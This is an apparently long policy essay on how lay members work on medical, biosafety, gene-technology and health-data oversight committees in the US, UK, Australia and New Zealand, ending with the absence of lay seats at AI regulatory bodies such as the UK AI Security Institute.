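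Members of these committees vote at the same moment, so nobody can wait to see how a specialist votes, and then they state their votes and reasons aloud for the public record. Researchers can therefore compare the representatives' votes with those of the scientists, which is impossible with the HFEA's minutes.

A useful study would analyze consumer and patient representatives separately. Someone dying of a disease may accept a risky drug on weak evidence because the alternative is worse, while a consumer representative may worry about healthier people who will take it for years. If one group votes for approval more often than the scientists and the other less often, averaging the two would make lay members appear to vote like the scientists.

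A study of lay members' influence should concentrate on close votes, which are more informative than lopsided ones. When the evidence for a drug is overwhelming, a patient who votes with the majority may be deferring to the experts or may have drawn the same conclusion from the data. Researchers would also have to read the transcripts, because votes alone would not show that several doctors changed their minds after a patient explained that a side effect they considered minor would stop her from working.

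### Would people trust the decisions more?

Studies so far have measured only boards' decisions. Law and Hansen counted disciplinary actions, Public Citizen counts the serious ones, and Allensworth and Gallagher compared penalties. None asked patients whether they had more confidence in a board because it had lay members.

Yet the government changed the GMC in large part to reassure people that doctors no longer controlled the regulation of doctors. It could have achieved that without changing the outcome of any case, or failed even as decisions improved. A survey showing that trust in the GMC rose after 2009 wouldn't show that lay members caused the rise, because the new tribunals, the lower standard of proof and the passing of time since Shipman could all have contributed.

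Most Americans don't know that state medical boards exist, according to the 2024 paper, which cites a Harris poll, so the boards' membership can't reassure them. They may start to care when a scandal puts a board in the news, but by then they are likely to judge it by what it failed to do.

Doctors' trust matters too, because boards depend on them to report dangerous colleagues. A doctor may keep quiet if she thinks lay members will misunderstand a difficult operation. But she may be more willing to report if she thinks they will keep the board from protecting a surgeon its doctors trained with. A survey could ask doctors about this by describing the same complaint to all of them and varying only who sits on the panel.

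## What have lay members done on gene technology, biosafety and scientific advisory committees?

Committees that oversee gene technology have to judge experiments in advance, sometimes while scientists disagree about what could go wrong, whereas medical boards mostly judge harm a doctor has already done. In 1976 an American city gave one of these questions to a panel with no research scientists. Most later bodies have either placed a few outsiders among the experts or set up a separate committee for community views.

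### Cambridge, 1976

In the early 1970s, Paul Berg, Janet Mertz and other researchers at Stanford University found a way to insert foreign DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1974, a panel of scientists led by Berg warned that some recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different sources) might be dangerous, for example if a bacterium engineered to resist antibiotics escaped. The following year, scientists met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions. According to Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022), some people wanted laboratory technicians, custodians and other members of the public to take part, but the attendees were mostly senior scientists, with a few lawyers and officials.

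The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of American biomedical research, issued safety guidelines in 1976. The guidelines sorted experiments into four levels of physical containment, from P1 for the safest to P4 for the most dangerous. Harvard University was then planning a new virus and genetics laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and alarmed residents took the matter to the city council.

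The molecular biologist Maxine Singer attended a packed hearing for the NIH, but Councillor David Clem wasn't reassured. He objected to letting "one agency with a vested interest" start, fund and encourage the research and then police it. Science for the People, an organisation of radical scientists, argued more broadly in *Dealing With Experts* that a scientist can gain publications, esteem and a career from a discovery, and so may disagree with most working people about which risks are worth taking.

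After a second meeting, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. It also set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to study the hazards and advise the council. In early August the city named nine members, none of them research scientists, though several worked in public health. They included a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business, a doctor, a structural engineer, a nun who worked in a hospital, and Sheldon Krimsky, who taught urban and environmental policy at Tufts University.

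The members had to learn the science from people who disagreed about it. They met for more than 100 hours over about four months and heard from more than 35 experts. At one session, they sat as a jury while scientists on each side argued their case and cross-examined their opponents. This was a sensible way to teach beginners, because the opposing scientists could challenge any guess presented as fact.

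In January 1977 the board recommended letting the research go ahead in P3 laboratories under the NIH guidelines, with extra conditions. Researchers doing P3 experiments would have to use weakened strains of bacteria, test the new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, and try to monitor whether any survived in laboratory workers. The board also wanted a permanent city committee to oversee the work. The council wrote the main recommendations into a city law that February.

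The Harvard Crimson quoted George Wald, a biologist who opposed the research, as saying that the board had done a "highly successful job educating itself". Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, also admired the result. Wald's praise is more convincing than Meselson's because the board had rejected Wald's position.

The panel relied on others' work to assess the danger, however. It started with the NIH's containment levels and took many of its additional conditions from other groups that had studied the research. Its own contribution was to decide whether those precautions were enough for a crowded city, and residents had a good claim to make that judgement. The extra rules may have been stricter than necessary. By 1987 the NIH had relaxed its own guidelines so far that only about 16 per cent of the research they originally covered still needed prior review. But the panel's caution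 did little harm. It delayed some experiments by roughly half a year, and the city later became a centre of biotechnology.

Cambridge still requires anyone doing recombinant DNA research to have a biosafety committee, even if they receive no NIH money, and an independent city committee can review proposed research. Few other cities followed. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed moving regulation to an independent commission, but the major scientific organisations helped to defeat his bill, and most of the country kept the system that Clem had objected to.

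### Two outsiders on every biosafety committee

Under that system, an institution with NIH funding for this kind of research must have its own institutional biosafety committee, which decides whether the planned precautions are adequate before an experiment starts. Section IV-B-2 of the NIH Guidelines requires at least five members. At least two must have no other tie to the institution and must "represent the interest of the surrounding community" in health and the environment (quoted in University of Kansas Medical Center, *Committee Membership*). NIH (2011) told institutions that these two members must still be local to the research site when an outside company runs the committee.

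On a committee of five, the two outsiders would have 40 per cent of the votes, a larger share than public members have on most state medical boards. But the rule doesn't restrict their profession, so a virologist from another university in the same city could fill either seat.

Unaffiliated members of institutional biosafety committees were often scientists. In 1987 the General Accounting Office (GAO), now the Government Accountability Office, sent a questionnaire to the chairs of all 312 registered committees and got 261 replies. GAO's *Role of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (1987) found that unaffiliated members came mostly from genetic engineering, which the chairs themselves considered the least useful background for the role. They thought public health was the most useful, but only about a quarter of committees had an unaffiliated member from that field. Chairs may have asked people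 they knew, as Klitzman later found on ethics committees.

The chairs were fairly positive about the people they had:

| What chairs thought of unaffiliated members in 1987 | Share of chairs |
|---|---|
| Would keep them even if the rules didn't require it | 76% |
| They raise the community's concerns, improve the review or keep it impartial | About 70% for each |
| They raise scientific issues that nobody else would have raised | 42% at public institutions, 63% at companies |
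| Disagreed that they contribute very little | 59% |
| Disagreed that the committee spends too long explaining technical matters to them | 75% |

These figures are weak evidence about lay members, because so many of the unaffiliated members were scientists. A genetic engineer, for example, would rarely need a committee to explain gene splicing. The scientists' presence may also explain the gap between companies and public institutions, since a small company with a narrow range of staff would learn more from an outside scientist than a large university would. The chairs were also describing committees they ran, and nobody asked the unaffiliated members whether they agreed.

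Fifty-four per cent of chairs did not think unaffiliated members were a valuable way to tell the community about the research. Few committees tried other ways. Only 9 per cent of committees at public institutions encouraged open meetings, and none at companies did.

Even a forceful outside member can't object to an experiment that the committee never sees. About a third of committee chairs at public institutions thought it at least somewhat likely that researchers were doing work that required review without the committee's knowledge. In June 1987, a professor at Montana State University injected genetically altered bacteria into elm trees. About a month later, the professor asked the university's biosafety committee, which had been set up only in December 1986, to review the project. The committee later decided that the NIH guidelines probably didn't cover the experiment, although federal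 environmental rules did.

Other critics doubted that some committees were working. *Institutional biosafety committees and public participation* (Dutton and Hochheimer, 1982) assessed the system in the journal Nature. The encyclopedia article *Institutional Biosafety Committees* lists Dutton and Hochheimer among those who said some committees met too rarely or too informally. In 2004 the activist Edward Hammond asked 390 committees for their minutes. He told Undark that Utah State University had no record of its committee ever meeting.

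Undark's reporter was only slightly more successful in late 2021. Of eight institutions in the New York area, four eventually sent minutes and an invitation to a meeting, and a fifth had minutes ready after nearly five months. The reporter watched three meetings and found the discussions brisk. When a Columbia University laboratory wanted to study the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, a community member asked whether its procedures were good enough to keep the two from mixing.

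People hope a community member will ask this kind of question, since a hybrid of the two viruses could endanger the whole neighbourhood. The member who asked it had expertise in clinical research. Someone without that expertise might have had the same worry but would have found it harder to judge the laboratory's answer.

Community members are often scientists or biosafety specialists, according to Undark. UCSF's *Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC)* page, for example, lists three community members, including a retired director of health and safety at Stanford's medical school and a senior specialist in safety and risk. They have relevant knowledge and don't work for the university, but they come from the profession that runs laboratory safety and probably share its views about which risks are normal. Zach Adelman, who used to chair the committee at Virginia Tech, said of the NIH's hopes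 for community involvement, "I don't think that mission that NIH had in mind is fulfilled anywhere."

In Boston, an independent committee convened by the city's public health commission must approve research in the two highest-security classes of laboratory. For the riskiest work, the city council also has 30 days to raise concerns, a power it had never used by 2022. The university whose work is under review doesn't appoint the outsiders on these bodies. Kate Mellouk, who oversaw research compliance at Boston University, thought that local rules didn't necessarily make anyone safer and said the delays sometimes frustrated scientists. She had an interest in the matter, but nobody has shown that she is wrong.

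### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Outsiders can now check the committees more easily, because institutions must post the minutes of meetings held since 1 June 2025 on their public websites and can't black out members' names.

In August 2026 the NIH proposed replacing its guidelines. The draft policy in its *Request for Comment* (2026) would cover some toxins and natural germs that cause human disease, as well as genetically modified organisms other than plants. It would keep the two unaffiliated members and explicitly give them a vote. Comments closed on 19 October, and the policy would take effect six months after the NIH publishes a final version.

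The draft would also let a committee delegate some decisions to one member or a small group. The current rules require the full committee to review everything that needs its approval. Under the draft, a delegate could approve research with natural germs that cause moderate disease, research with common cell lines and several other categories of work, according to the comparison by NIH (2026). The list does not require the delegate to be an unaffiliated member. Institutions will probably choose a safety officer or a scientist, who can do the work quickly.

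Delegated approval makes sense for an experiment that a committee would approve in two minutes. It would also legalise an existing practice, since surveys in 2002, 2007 and 2010 found many committees breaking the rules by approving research without the full committee. But the outsiders would lose their vote on the cases a delegate handled, much as lay members of the HFEA have no vote on routine clinic licences. They would see a list of the approvals afterwards and could complain if a delegate had treated something dangerous as routine.

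In its new template for minutes, NIH (2026) recommends that the quorum for full meetings include at least one unaffiliated member. William & Mary, a university in Virginia, already requires this. Because NIH only recommends it, a committee elsewhere could presumably approve a risky experiment while both community members were away.

The template asks for each member's role or expertise and the number of votes for and against, but committees don't have to record who said what. Researchers could use the posted minutes to count how many community members are really lay and how often they attend, though not to tell whether those members speak.

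### Why Australia separated ethics from science

Under Australia's Gene Technology Act 2000, one official, the Gene Technology Regulator, decides whether to license work with genetically modified organisms. Two committees advise the regulator and the ministers responsible for the scheme, but neither can grant or refuse a licence.

The Gene Technology Technical Advisory Committee advises on science, so it is the committee that considers whether a particular crop is safe enough to plant. The committee's functions include advice on applications made under the Act, according to Right to Know's *Gene Technology Technical Advisory Committee* page. The Gene Technology Ethics and Community Consultative Committee advises on ethical questions, codes of practice and how to consult the public. When someone wants to release a modified organism into the environment, the regulator can ask this second committee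 about consultation and how to explain the risks, according to the *Gene Technology Ethics and Community Consultative Committee (GTECCC)* page from the regulator's office (OGTR).

The Australian Parliament's *The expert committees and ministerial council* records that the bill senators examined required the minister to appoint a layperson to the technical committee. Many people had asked for this during consultation, and an earlier advisory committee had included a lay member. Several submissions also called for a member of the community group and a member of the ethics committee to sit with the scientists. The regulator's interim office told the senators that the bill required all three committees to share members, but the senators found that its requirements were narrower.

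The ethics and community committee has been made up of experts in ethical and legal questions, a different subject from the technical committee's, rather than ordinary people. Its chair for 2026 to 2029 is a law professor with a science degree who has spent almost two decades on bodies advising the regulator, according to OGTR's *Gene Technology Ethics and Community Consultative Committee 2026-2029* (2026). OGTR's *Gene Technology Ethics and Community Consultative Committee 2020-2023* (2023) lists an earlier membership that included a specialist in health ethics and another member with a science degree and a doctorate. These people know much more about the ethical and legal questions than a random citizen would.

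Australia originally had three committees, including one for ethics and one for the community. The Australian Parliament's *Gene Technology Amendment Act 2007* merged the ethics and community committees from January 2008, but ethics remained separate from science. SeedQuest's *National Framework for the Development of Ethical Principles in Gene Technology* (2006), a reposted statement, says many of the people consulted on the original law felt that ethics must be "quite separate" from the regulator's scientific work, with advice on ethics going straight to ministers.

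Governments also limited what the regulator could consider. According to an interview published by BioSpectrum India, it may weigh risks to health, safety and the environment, but not whether a crop will sell, partly because members of the public had feared that economic arguments would distract the regulator from protecting people.

The separation has advantages. The regulator can tell a company that is refused a licence which physical risk was too great, so the company doesn't have to guess at a committee's moral views. Elected ministers, who can lose their jobs over their decisions, settle the moral questions. They can ask the ethics committee whether some kinds of work should be off limits for ethical reasons, and adopt a policy principle that binds the regulator. One such principle could affect more research than a lay member would in years of voting on single applications. The ethicists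 and community members can also talk without geneticists correcting them.

The main disadvantage is that technical assessments also contain value judgements. Suppose a modified crop could breed with a wild relative. Biologists can estimate how often that would happen, but someone has to decide whether a slightly hardier wild plant counts as harm, and how sure the regulator must be that it won't spread. Under the Australian system, the committee best suited to discuss those questions doesn't advise on the application. The technical committee's layperson would have to raise them alone, among specialists, on a committee whose stated job is science.

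The ethics committee also depends on being asked, because its function, as described in the Australian Government Directory's *Gene Technology Ethics and Community Consultative Committee* entry, is to give advice on request. A regulator or minister can therefore avoid advice on an awkward subject by not asking for it. Overlapping membership could reduce both problems, because a member who sat on both committees could tell the ethicists what the scientists were taking for granted.

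### New Zealand's unfinished bill

New Zealand modelled its reform on Australia, according to an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, but did not copy the ethics and community committee. The New Zealand Parliament's *Gene Technology Bill* (2024) proposed a single regulator inside the Environmental Protection Authority, advised by a technical committee. The regulator could also seek advice from a Māori Advisory Committee if an activity could seriously harm the relationship between Māori and the native species for which they act as guardians, or *kaitiaki*.

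That committee has a different purpose from a lay seat. The New Zealand Government wanted the new system to meet the Crown's obligations under the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between the Crown and Māori chiefs. The committee's members would speak for Māori, who have rights under that treaty, on one category of effects. Neither committee would have a member appointed to give a non-expert's view of gene editing in general.

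Lauren Baal made a similar complaint in *Gene tech law rewrite has a gaping ethics gap*, asking who would help the country with the ethical and social questions. Shane Reti, then the science minister, had told MPs in March 2025 that environmental ethics was "not part of my current thinking". Parliament can settle the ethical questions that MPs foresee when it passes the law, but a law intended to last for decades will also apply to techniques that nobody in Parliament has debated.

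Even the narrower Māori committee divided the governing coalition. ACT, a small party that favours less regulation, wanted the committee removed and told the NZ Herald that it risked tying up science in "co-governed bureaucracy". New Zealand First, the other small party, wanted the whole bill dropped. Newstalk ZB's *Industry observers warn NZ is lagging behind amidst gene-tech indecision* reported that New Zealand First was concerned about health, environmental safety and losing a market advantage.

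The bill was still at its second reading in August 2026. On 23 September, Parliament sat for the last time before the November election, leaving more than 60 bills unfinished, according to News Wire's *Parliament rises for the 2026 election with 60 bills unfinished* (2026). A new Parliament can vote to revive lapsed bills. Unless it revives and passes this one, gene technology stays under the Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Act 1996, which the government had hoped to replace.

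### Do lay members fall silent or turn into experts?

British researchers have asked whether lay members change anything on scientific committees. *The Received Wisdom*, a 2006 pamphlet by Jack Stilgoe, Alan Irwin and Kevin Jones for the think tank Demos, argued that government should open up expert advice to a wider range of people and questions. In 2008 the three wrote a study with Michael Farrelly for the environment department on lay membership. The worry, as in *Un espace d'engagement citoyen*, is that a committee will appoint lay members and carry on as before.

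Lay members may stop speaking if they can't follow the discussion, or start to think like the specialists if they study hard enough to follow it. Lay seats on technical bodies would be close to useless if these were the only possible outcomes.

There is little evidence that lay members stay silent on these committees. Scientists dominate many ethics committees, but nobody has published comparable recordings from biosafety committees or from Australia's technical committee. The 1987 survey is consistent with either view, since 59 per cent of chairs rejected the idea that unaffiliated members contribute very little, but up to 41 per cent did not.

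There is better evidence that lay seats go to experts, but most of these people were experts before they joined. Institutions picked people who could already do the job, including the genetic engineers of 1987 and the safety specialists on today's rosters. A rule like the UK's, which bars people with professional experience in the field from lay seats on drug-trial committees, would change that, but training or shorter terms would not.

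The Cambridge residents learned enough to question specialists without deferring to them or taking on their habits, and they reached a conclusion that neither camp had proposed. The board had no scientists to defer to, because the experts came as witnesses and disagreed in front of the members. The residents also had months to study one question and then disbanded, so they had little time to absorb the profession's habits.

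A permanent committee could copy part of Cambridge's approach by hearing from two specialists who disagree and letting its lay members question them before the committee's scientists give their views. But its members couldn't spend as long on each application as Cambridge spent on its single question. Adelman said that each application at Virginia Tech ran to between 50 and 100 pages, and a member who gave every one that much attention would need to do it full time. Lay members might do more good by spending their time on the few applications where the danger extends beyond the laboratory, and on the general rules that decide which experiments get a full review.

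## How do lay members work with confidential information?

Lay members of a biosafety committee can discuss most of what they read, and their institution has to post the minutes. Other committees handle information that must stay secret, so it is harder to say how much their lay members should see and how the public can check their work.

Information is kept confidential for different reasons. Personal data is protected for the sake of the people it describes, and trade secrets because they give a company an advantage over its competitors. Governments classify material when its release could harm the country, and restrict it to people they have vetted. Other findings, such as a way to break into a hospital's computers, are dangerous because they would help an attacker, even if they are unclassified and contain no patient data.

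### Patient records without consent

Researchers studying the records of 50,000 people can rarely ask each person for permission. HDR UK's *The legal framework governing access to health data for research* explains that doctors' duty of confidentiality lasts even after a patient dies, but that regulations from 2002 allow approved medical research in England and Wales to use confidential records without consent in some circumstances.

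The Confidentiality Advisory Group (CAG) advises on requests for confidential patient records but doesn't decide them. *Schedule 7 The Health Research Authority* (2014), part of the Care Act, requires the Health Research Authority to appoint the group. The Health Research Authority decides on requests for research, and the health secretary decides on requests for other uses, such as audits of hospital care. If either approves a request, whoever holds the records can share them without breaching the duty of confidentiality.

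The group has up to 30 members, and lay and expert members do the same job, according to the Health Research Authority's *Information for potential Confidentiality Advice Group members*. They receive the application form and supporting documents, which might include a diagram of where the data will go and a draft leaflet for patients. They judge whether the researchers could instead get consent or use anonymous data, whether the benefits outweigh the intrusion, and whether patients will hear about the study and have a chance to opt out. Members do not need to read anyone's medical record to do this, so a careless lay member could leak a research plan but not a patient's diagnosis.

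New members of the Confidentiality Advisory Group (CAG) face light checks. The Health Research Authority's *Become a CAG member*, a recruitment notice open until 22 December 2026, mentions proof of identity and of the right to work in the UK, but no security vetting. Members attend at least seven of the 20 meetings a year, which are held on Thursday mornings and last up to four hours, and spend five or six hours reading before each one. Including some smaller reviews, the work takes roughly 75 hours a year and is unpaid, so people who would lose wages by taking a weekday morning off are unlikely to apply. The Health Research Authority's *Community Committee March 2025 Minutes* (2025) record that it was taking legal advice about the lack of payment, because it offers to pay other members of the public who help it.

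The Health Research Authority also describes lay members in two ways. Its older guidance for applicants describes them as people with experience of healthcare as a patient, service user or carer. Its newer recruitment page asks for people with no professional experience of delivering care, conducting research or managing information. Sara Randall, a lay member and professor featured on that page, says she spent much of her "professional career collecting, analysing and thinking about data". She fits the description in the guidance if she has been a patient, but she hardly fits the one on the recruitment page.

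### Genetic tests in Wales

In one of Randall's cases, researchers at Cardiff University wanted to know whether sex, income, language or where people live affects who gets genetic testing. They applied to use the records of everyone referred to the Welsh genomics service over 30 years, between 50,000 and 100,000 people.

The plan, set out in the Health Research Authority's *March 2025 Sub Committee CAG minutes* (2025), kept names and test data apart once they left the service:

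1. The researchers would prepare two files at the genomics service, joined by a study code.
2. The file with names, dates of birth and NHS numbers would go to the body that runs digital services for the Welsh NHS, which would give each person an anonymous code.
3. The other file, without names, would go to a research databank.
4. The digital body would send the databank a list matching the study codes to the anonymous codes, so that the databank could connect each person's data to the anonymous records it already held.

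The researchers still needed support from the CAG because they would see identifiable records during the preparation of the files.

The group gave provisional support and asked for changes. It thought the information sheet was too complicated for a lay reader and suggested giving people two months to opt out. It also wanted the researchers to consult more people, including some whose genetic tests had been negative.

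The researchers rewrote the sheet and tested it on a branch of the Women's Institute, where some members knew about genetic testing from their own families. They contacted charities for people with the relevant conditions, and four replied. A sub-committee of three, with Randall as the only lay member, then considered the replies by correspondence.

The sub-committee noticed that the researchers hadn't mentioned asking anyone about the use of confidential records without consent, which is the question the CAG exists to consider. It still advised the Health Research Authority to support the study, on condition that the researchers raise the subject with patient representatives and report back at the first annual review. The decision is defensible, since the databank would receive no names, but it made the consultation much less useful because the researchers could have used the records before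 reporting back.

The minutes attribute every opinion to "the CAG", so they don't show whether Randall spotted the omission or whether she would have preferred to wait.

Not every sub-committee that month had a lay member. The one on a follow-up study of children who had been in intensive care had three experts and no lay members, while the one on a bowel cancer registry had three lay members and the group's chair. These panels only check applicants' replies to questions the CAG has already asked, so a missing lay member matters less than it would at the first discussion. The minutes also list Dan Roulstone, a management consultant, as a lay member on several panels and as an expert on another, probably by mistake, which would mislead anyone counting lay members.

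Roulstone became the CAG's vice chair in autumn 2025. In the Health Research Authority's *Meet our new Confidentiality Advisory Group Chair and Vice Chair* (2026), he argues that having a lay person among the chairs helps the group judge whether a project is in the public interest and whether its communications make sense to ordinary people. The questions about the Welsh study were of this kind, although an expert could have asked them too.

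### Independent members who aren't lay

NHS England, which runs the health service in England, holds national collections of patient data, and its Advisory Group for Data (AGD) advises on releasing them. The group includes NHS England staff and independent members, and the independent members must be in the majority, according to NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD) Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 15 May.

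Most of the members who are independent of NHS England are specialists in subjects such as ethics, statistics or general practice, rather than lay people. NHS England's *AGD minutes 8th May 2025* (2025) name one lay adviser, Miranda Winram, who was absent that day, and its *AGD minutes 11th June 2026* (2026) name another, Jenny Westaway. NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD) Meeting Minutes* (2026) list four independent members and two from NHS England at the 4 June 2026 meeting, but no lay adviser. So the rule protects the group from domination by NHS England's staff, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone from outside medicine, research or data management takes part.

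AGD's predecessor, the Independent Group Advising on the Release of Data, advised NHS Digital until that body merged into NHS England in 2023. NHS Digital's staff attended its meetings but weren't members. Giving officials seats may make the advice more practical, but it also means the organisation that wants to release the data helps write the advice on whether it should.

Members declare their interests at the start of each AGD meeting, and the minutes record them. NHS England's *AGD minutes 7th August 2025* (2025) record that Kirsty Irvine declared a professional link to two applications, one of them from Genomics England, where she held roles. The group agreed that this was not a conflict because she had no specific connection with the application or the staff involved. A stricter committee might have asked her to leave, and readers can question the decision only because AGD published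 her declaration.

The CAG could consider only the English and Welsh hospitals for a UK-wide registry of rare chest tumours. Requests for Scottish NHS records go to the Public Benefit and Privacy Panel for Health and Social Care, which includes lay members. The panel decides on behalf of the health boards that hold the records, so its lay members, unlike those on the CAG and AGD, help make the decision.

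AGD may soon advise DHSC instead of NHS England. The Health Bill would move NHS England's data functions to the health secretary, and DHSC would carry them out, according to the department's *Health Bill data and digital functions fact sheet*. NHS England's *A new chapter for the Advisory Group for Data* (2026) promises that the group will continue through the transition and calls it "an external check that keeps the system honest with itself". That check will matter more if a minister controls the data, because a minister has more reasons than a health agency to want it released.

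### When the lay majority sees a release only afterwards

The HFEA has a lay majority on its board, but its staff decide who can use its records. It keeps a register of fertility treatments, which can reveal that someone had IVF or was conceived with donor sperm. Under the HFEA's standing orders, a Register Research Panel decides whether researchers can see the register. The chief executive chooses the panel from the staff. At least five members must attend each meeting, and they meet in private.

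A researcher who disagrees with the panel can appeal to a second one, made up of the chief executive and the official responsible for information risk. One of these two also chooses the first panel, and so hears appeals against the decisions of a panel they chose.

The board acts as an oversight committee. It monitors the permissions, reads a report from the panel at least once a year and can recommend improvements. An oversight meeting needs at least four members to be valid. The standing orders let the appeal panel overturn a decision, but they don't list that power among the oversight committee's functions.

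This saves the board a lot of work, and the board can notice patterns, such as staff repeatedly approving vague requests. But by the time it reads the annual report, the researchers may have had the records for months. The CAG told the researchers following up the intensive-care children to warn families that nobody could opt out once the data had been disclosed. Lay members who want to prevent a harmful release therefore have to see the request before the data is released.

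At a research bank in Exeter, people with no special expertise approved access to volunteers' blood samples and data in advance, often with conditions. *Practical considerations in improving research through public involvement* (Jenner, Gilchrist and Baker, 2015) describes the bank's steering committee, which began with two "nominal lay members" and grew to 27 active ones. Between two and six attended each meeting, and the rest could send comments. They had no job description or compulsory training.

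Many of the members had given samples to the bank themselves, so they were deciding about their own data as well as other people's. That gave them a reason to be careful, but people who volunteer for research and then join its committee are probably keener on research than most. Jenner and his co-authors, who were a lay member, a researcher and the committee's chair, report no refusals or breaches. Their account shows that the arrangement was workable and popular with the people in it, but gives little evidence of how strict it was.

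### Beyond personal data

These committees have much less experience of the other kinds of secret.

| Kind of secret | What the committees have done with it |
|---|---|
| Personal data | CAG and AGD advise on requests for patient records; HFEA staff decide on requests for fertility records |
| Trade secrets | HFEA board members, lay and professional, can discuss commercially sensitive matters in private before a public meeting |
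| Classified material | Their published rules and minutes show no role in handling it |
| Findings that could help an attacker | CAG learns whether organisations have passed a security review, and publishes the result |

The security reviews are a small example of how to publish a dangerous fact safely. In March 2025 the CAG's public minutes recorded that the body running digital services for the Welsh NHS had not met minimum expectations in its latest review and had a plan to improve. The minutes didn't describe the weaknesses, which a hacker would want to know. But the CAG's members were also given only the result, so this doesn't show how lay members would handle a detailed description of a flaw.

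Governments sometimes give non-specialists access to classified material. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians, created by a 2017 law, consists of members of both houses of Parliament. They obtain a top-secret clearance, swear an oath and must keep what they learn secret even after they leave. They can read classified documents and question the intelligence agencies, though ministers can withhold some information. The committee sends its reports to the prime minister, who can order it to remove anything that would harm national security before Parliament sees them. If it does remove material, the committee must label the published version as revised and explain why.

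These politicians are outsiders to the agencies, but they aren't lay members in the usual sense, because only sitting parliamentarians can serve and the prime minister recommends them for appointment. The Canadian committee still shows that people who haven't made a career of secret work can review it. But a clearance means only that a government trusts someone with secrets, and a government could use vetting to keep out critics.

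### Delays, breaches and trust

Researchers often complain that committees slow them down. *What's CAG got to do with it?* (Mwale, 2025) calls on the Health Research Authority to refine the application process and consider how the CAG's approach applies to different kinds of research.

The median full review of a research application took 26 days from October to December 2025, against a target of 60, according to the Health Research Authority's *Confidentiality Advisory Group*. The Authority's *Our response to the creation of the new Health Data Research Service* reports that 99 per cent of applications met the target in 2024.

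Applicants may wait longer than the official count shows. Staff were already checking the security records for the chest tumour registry on 14 November 2024, and the CAG didn't finish until March 2025, at least 107 days later. Unless this was one of the rare cases that missed the target, the official count must leave out the time applicants spend answering questions. The applicants were also waiting for a research ethics committee until December, and they spent some of the time making a video for patients. The delay came partly from questions about what patients knew and thought, which lay members are there to ask, but nothing in the minutes suggests that a group of experts would have been quicker.

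The government wants faster access. It plans to reform the 2002 regulations and the approvals system by the end of 2026, according to Understanding Patient Data, an organisation that works on public confidence in how the NHS uses data.

A committee can't stop breaches in projects it never reviews, as the best-known English case involving an AI company shows. In 2017 the Information Commissioner found that the Royal Free hospital trust in London had broken data protection law by giving Google's DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test an app for detecting kidney injury. The trust had treated this as part of patients' direct care, which doesn't need the CAG's advice, so lay members had no chance to object. Outsiders on biosafety committees likewise can't object to experiments that nobody submits.

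There is little evidence on trust. The Health Research Authority hopes that the CAG will improve public confidence, but its performance page reports caseload and speed. The chest tumour researchers surveyed patients and carers through a patient charity's website. Of the 33 who answered, 30 felt very comfortable with the use of their own or a relative's data for research, and nobody felt uncomfortable. These respondents chose to take part, and healthy people or people with a more stigmatised condition might answer differently. The survey covered the registry but not who should oversee it, so it can't show whether lay members made anyone more comfortable.

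Connected by Data's *How can we ensure public data is shared in the public interest?* argues that a handful of lay members can't supply enough lived experience for all types of research. The CAG therefore requires applicants to consult patients themselves, and its lay members often end up judging the quality of those consultations.

### Can someone who keeps secrets answer to the public?

If secrecy prevents a lay member from explaining a decision, the public can't easily challenge that member. The lay member may then reassure people without being answerable to them, and the professionals on the same committee can also take credit for having had lay oversight.

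The usual reply is that a committee can publish its minutes and reasons while withholding confidential material. The Confidentiality Advisory Group (CAG) does this fairly well. The Health Research Authority's *Confidentiality Advisory Group meetings and minutes* (2025) lists 18 sets of published minutes from the group's full meetings in 2025. Outsiders can also ask to observe a meeting.

For the bowel cancer registry, the University of Oxford wanted to use the records of everyone in England and Wales with a diagnosis, or suspected diagnosis, since 1997, a group that grows by about 41,000 people a year. It had no full plan for telling them about this use. The sub-committee, three of whose four members were lay, supported the registry but said that no confidential data could be transferred until the CAG had approved a plan and the draft materials. Because the reasons for the decision are public,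 anyone can judge whether the members were too generous without seeing a patient's record.

Published minutes still leave gaps. They rarely attribute arguments to individuals, so readers can judge the CAG but not its lay members. Records can also be wrong. AGD's minutes for 11 June 2026 mention an incorrect number of patients in the CAG's public register. A committee can also leave out the most important part of a discussion. AGD's minutes of one discussion in August 2025 recorded only that members had given "confidential advice", so outsiders cannot tell whether the omission was justified.

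Those gaps matter more when the reasons for a decision are secret. If a committee allows the release of a chemical recipe, or of an AI model that is good at hacking, the public will want to know how dangerous the members thought it was, but a full answer might help people who want to misuse it. The members could publish who took part, how they voted and what kind of evidence they saw. That would at least expose a conflict of interest or a meeting with no lay member present, but it wouldn't let the public check whether the decision was right. Someone else with access to the full file would have to review the decision, and the public would have to trust that person too.

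## Who sits on the bodies that test and regulate AI today?

None of the main government bodies that test or regulate advanced AI is known to reserve a seat for a lay member. Several are offices run by directors, with no decision-making board for a lay member to join. The closest equivalents are seats for advocacy groups, which serve a different purpose.

### Britain's institute

Ministers created the UK's AI Security Institute in 2023 without legislation and could close it the same way. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, the government agreed that AI needed its own legislation and at the time planned to establish the institute in law. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* still found no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI.

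Even the institute's parent department is unclear. The institute began inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) described in August as scrapped. Responsibility has probably moved to the Cabinet Office, which announced the institute's new vice-chair and from which the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to MPs in September. But the institute's website still listed it under the old department at the end of November, when the institute published de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Anyone offered a lay seat would want to know which minister could decline to reappoint them.

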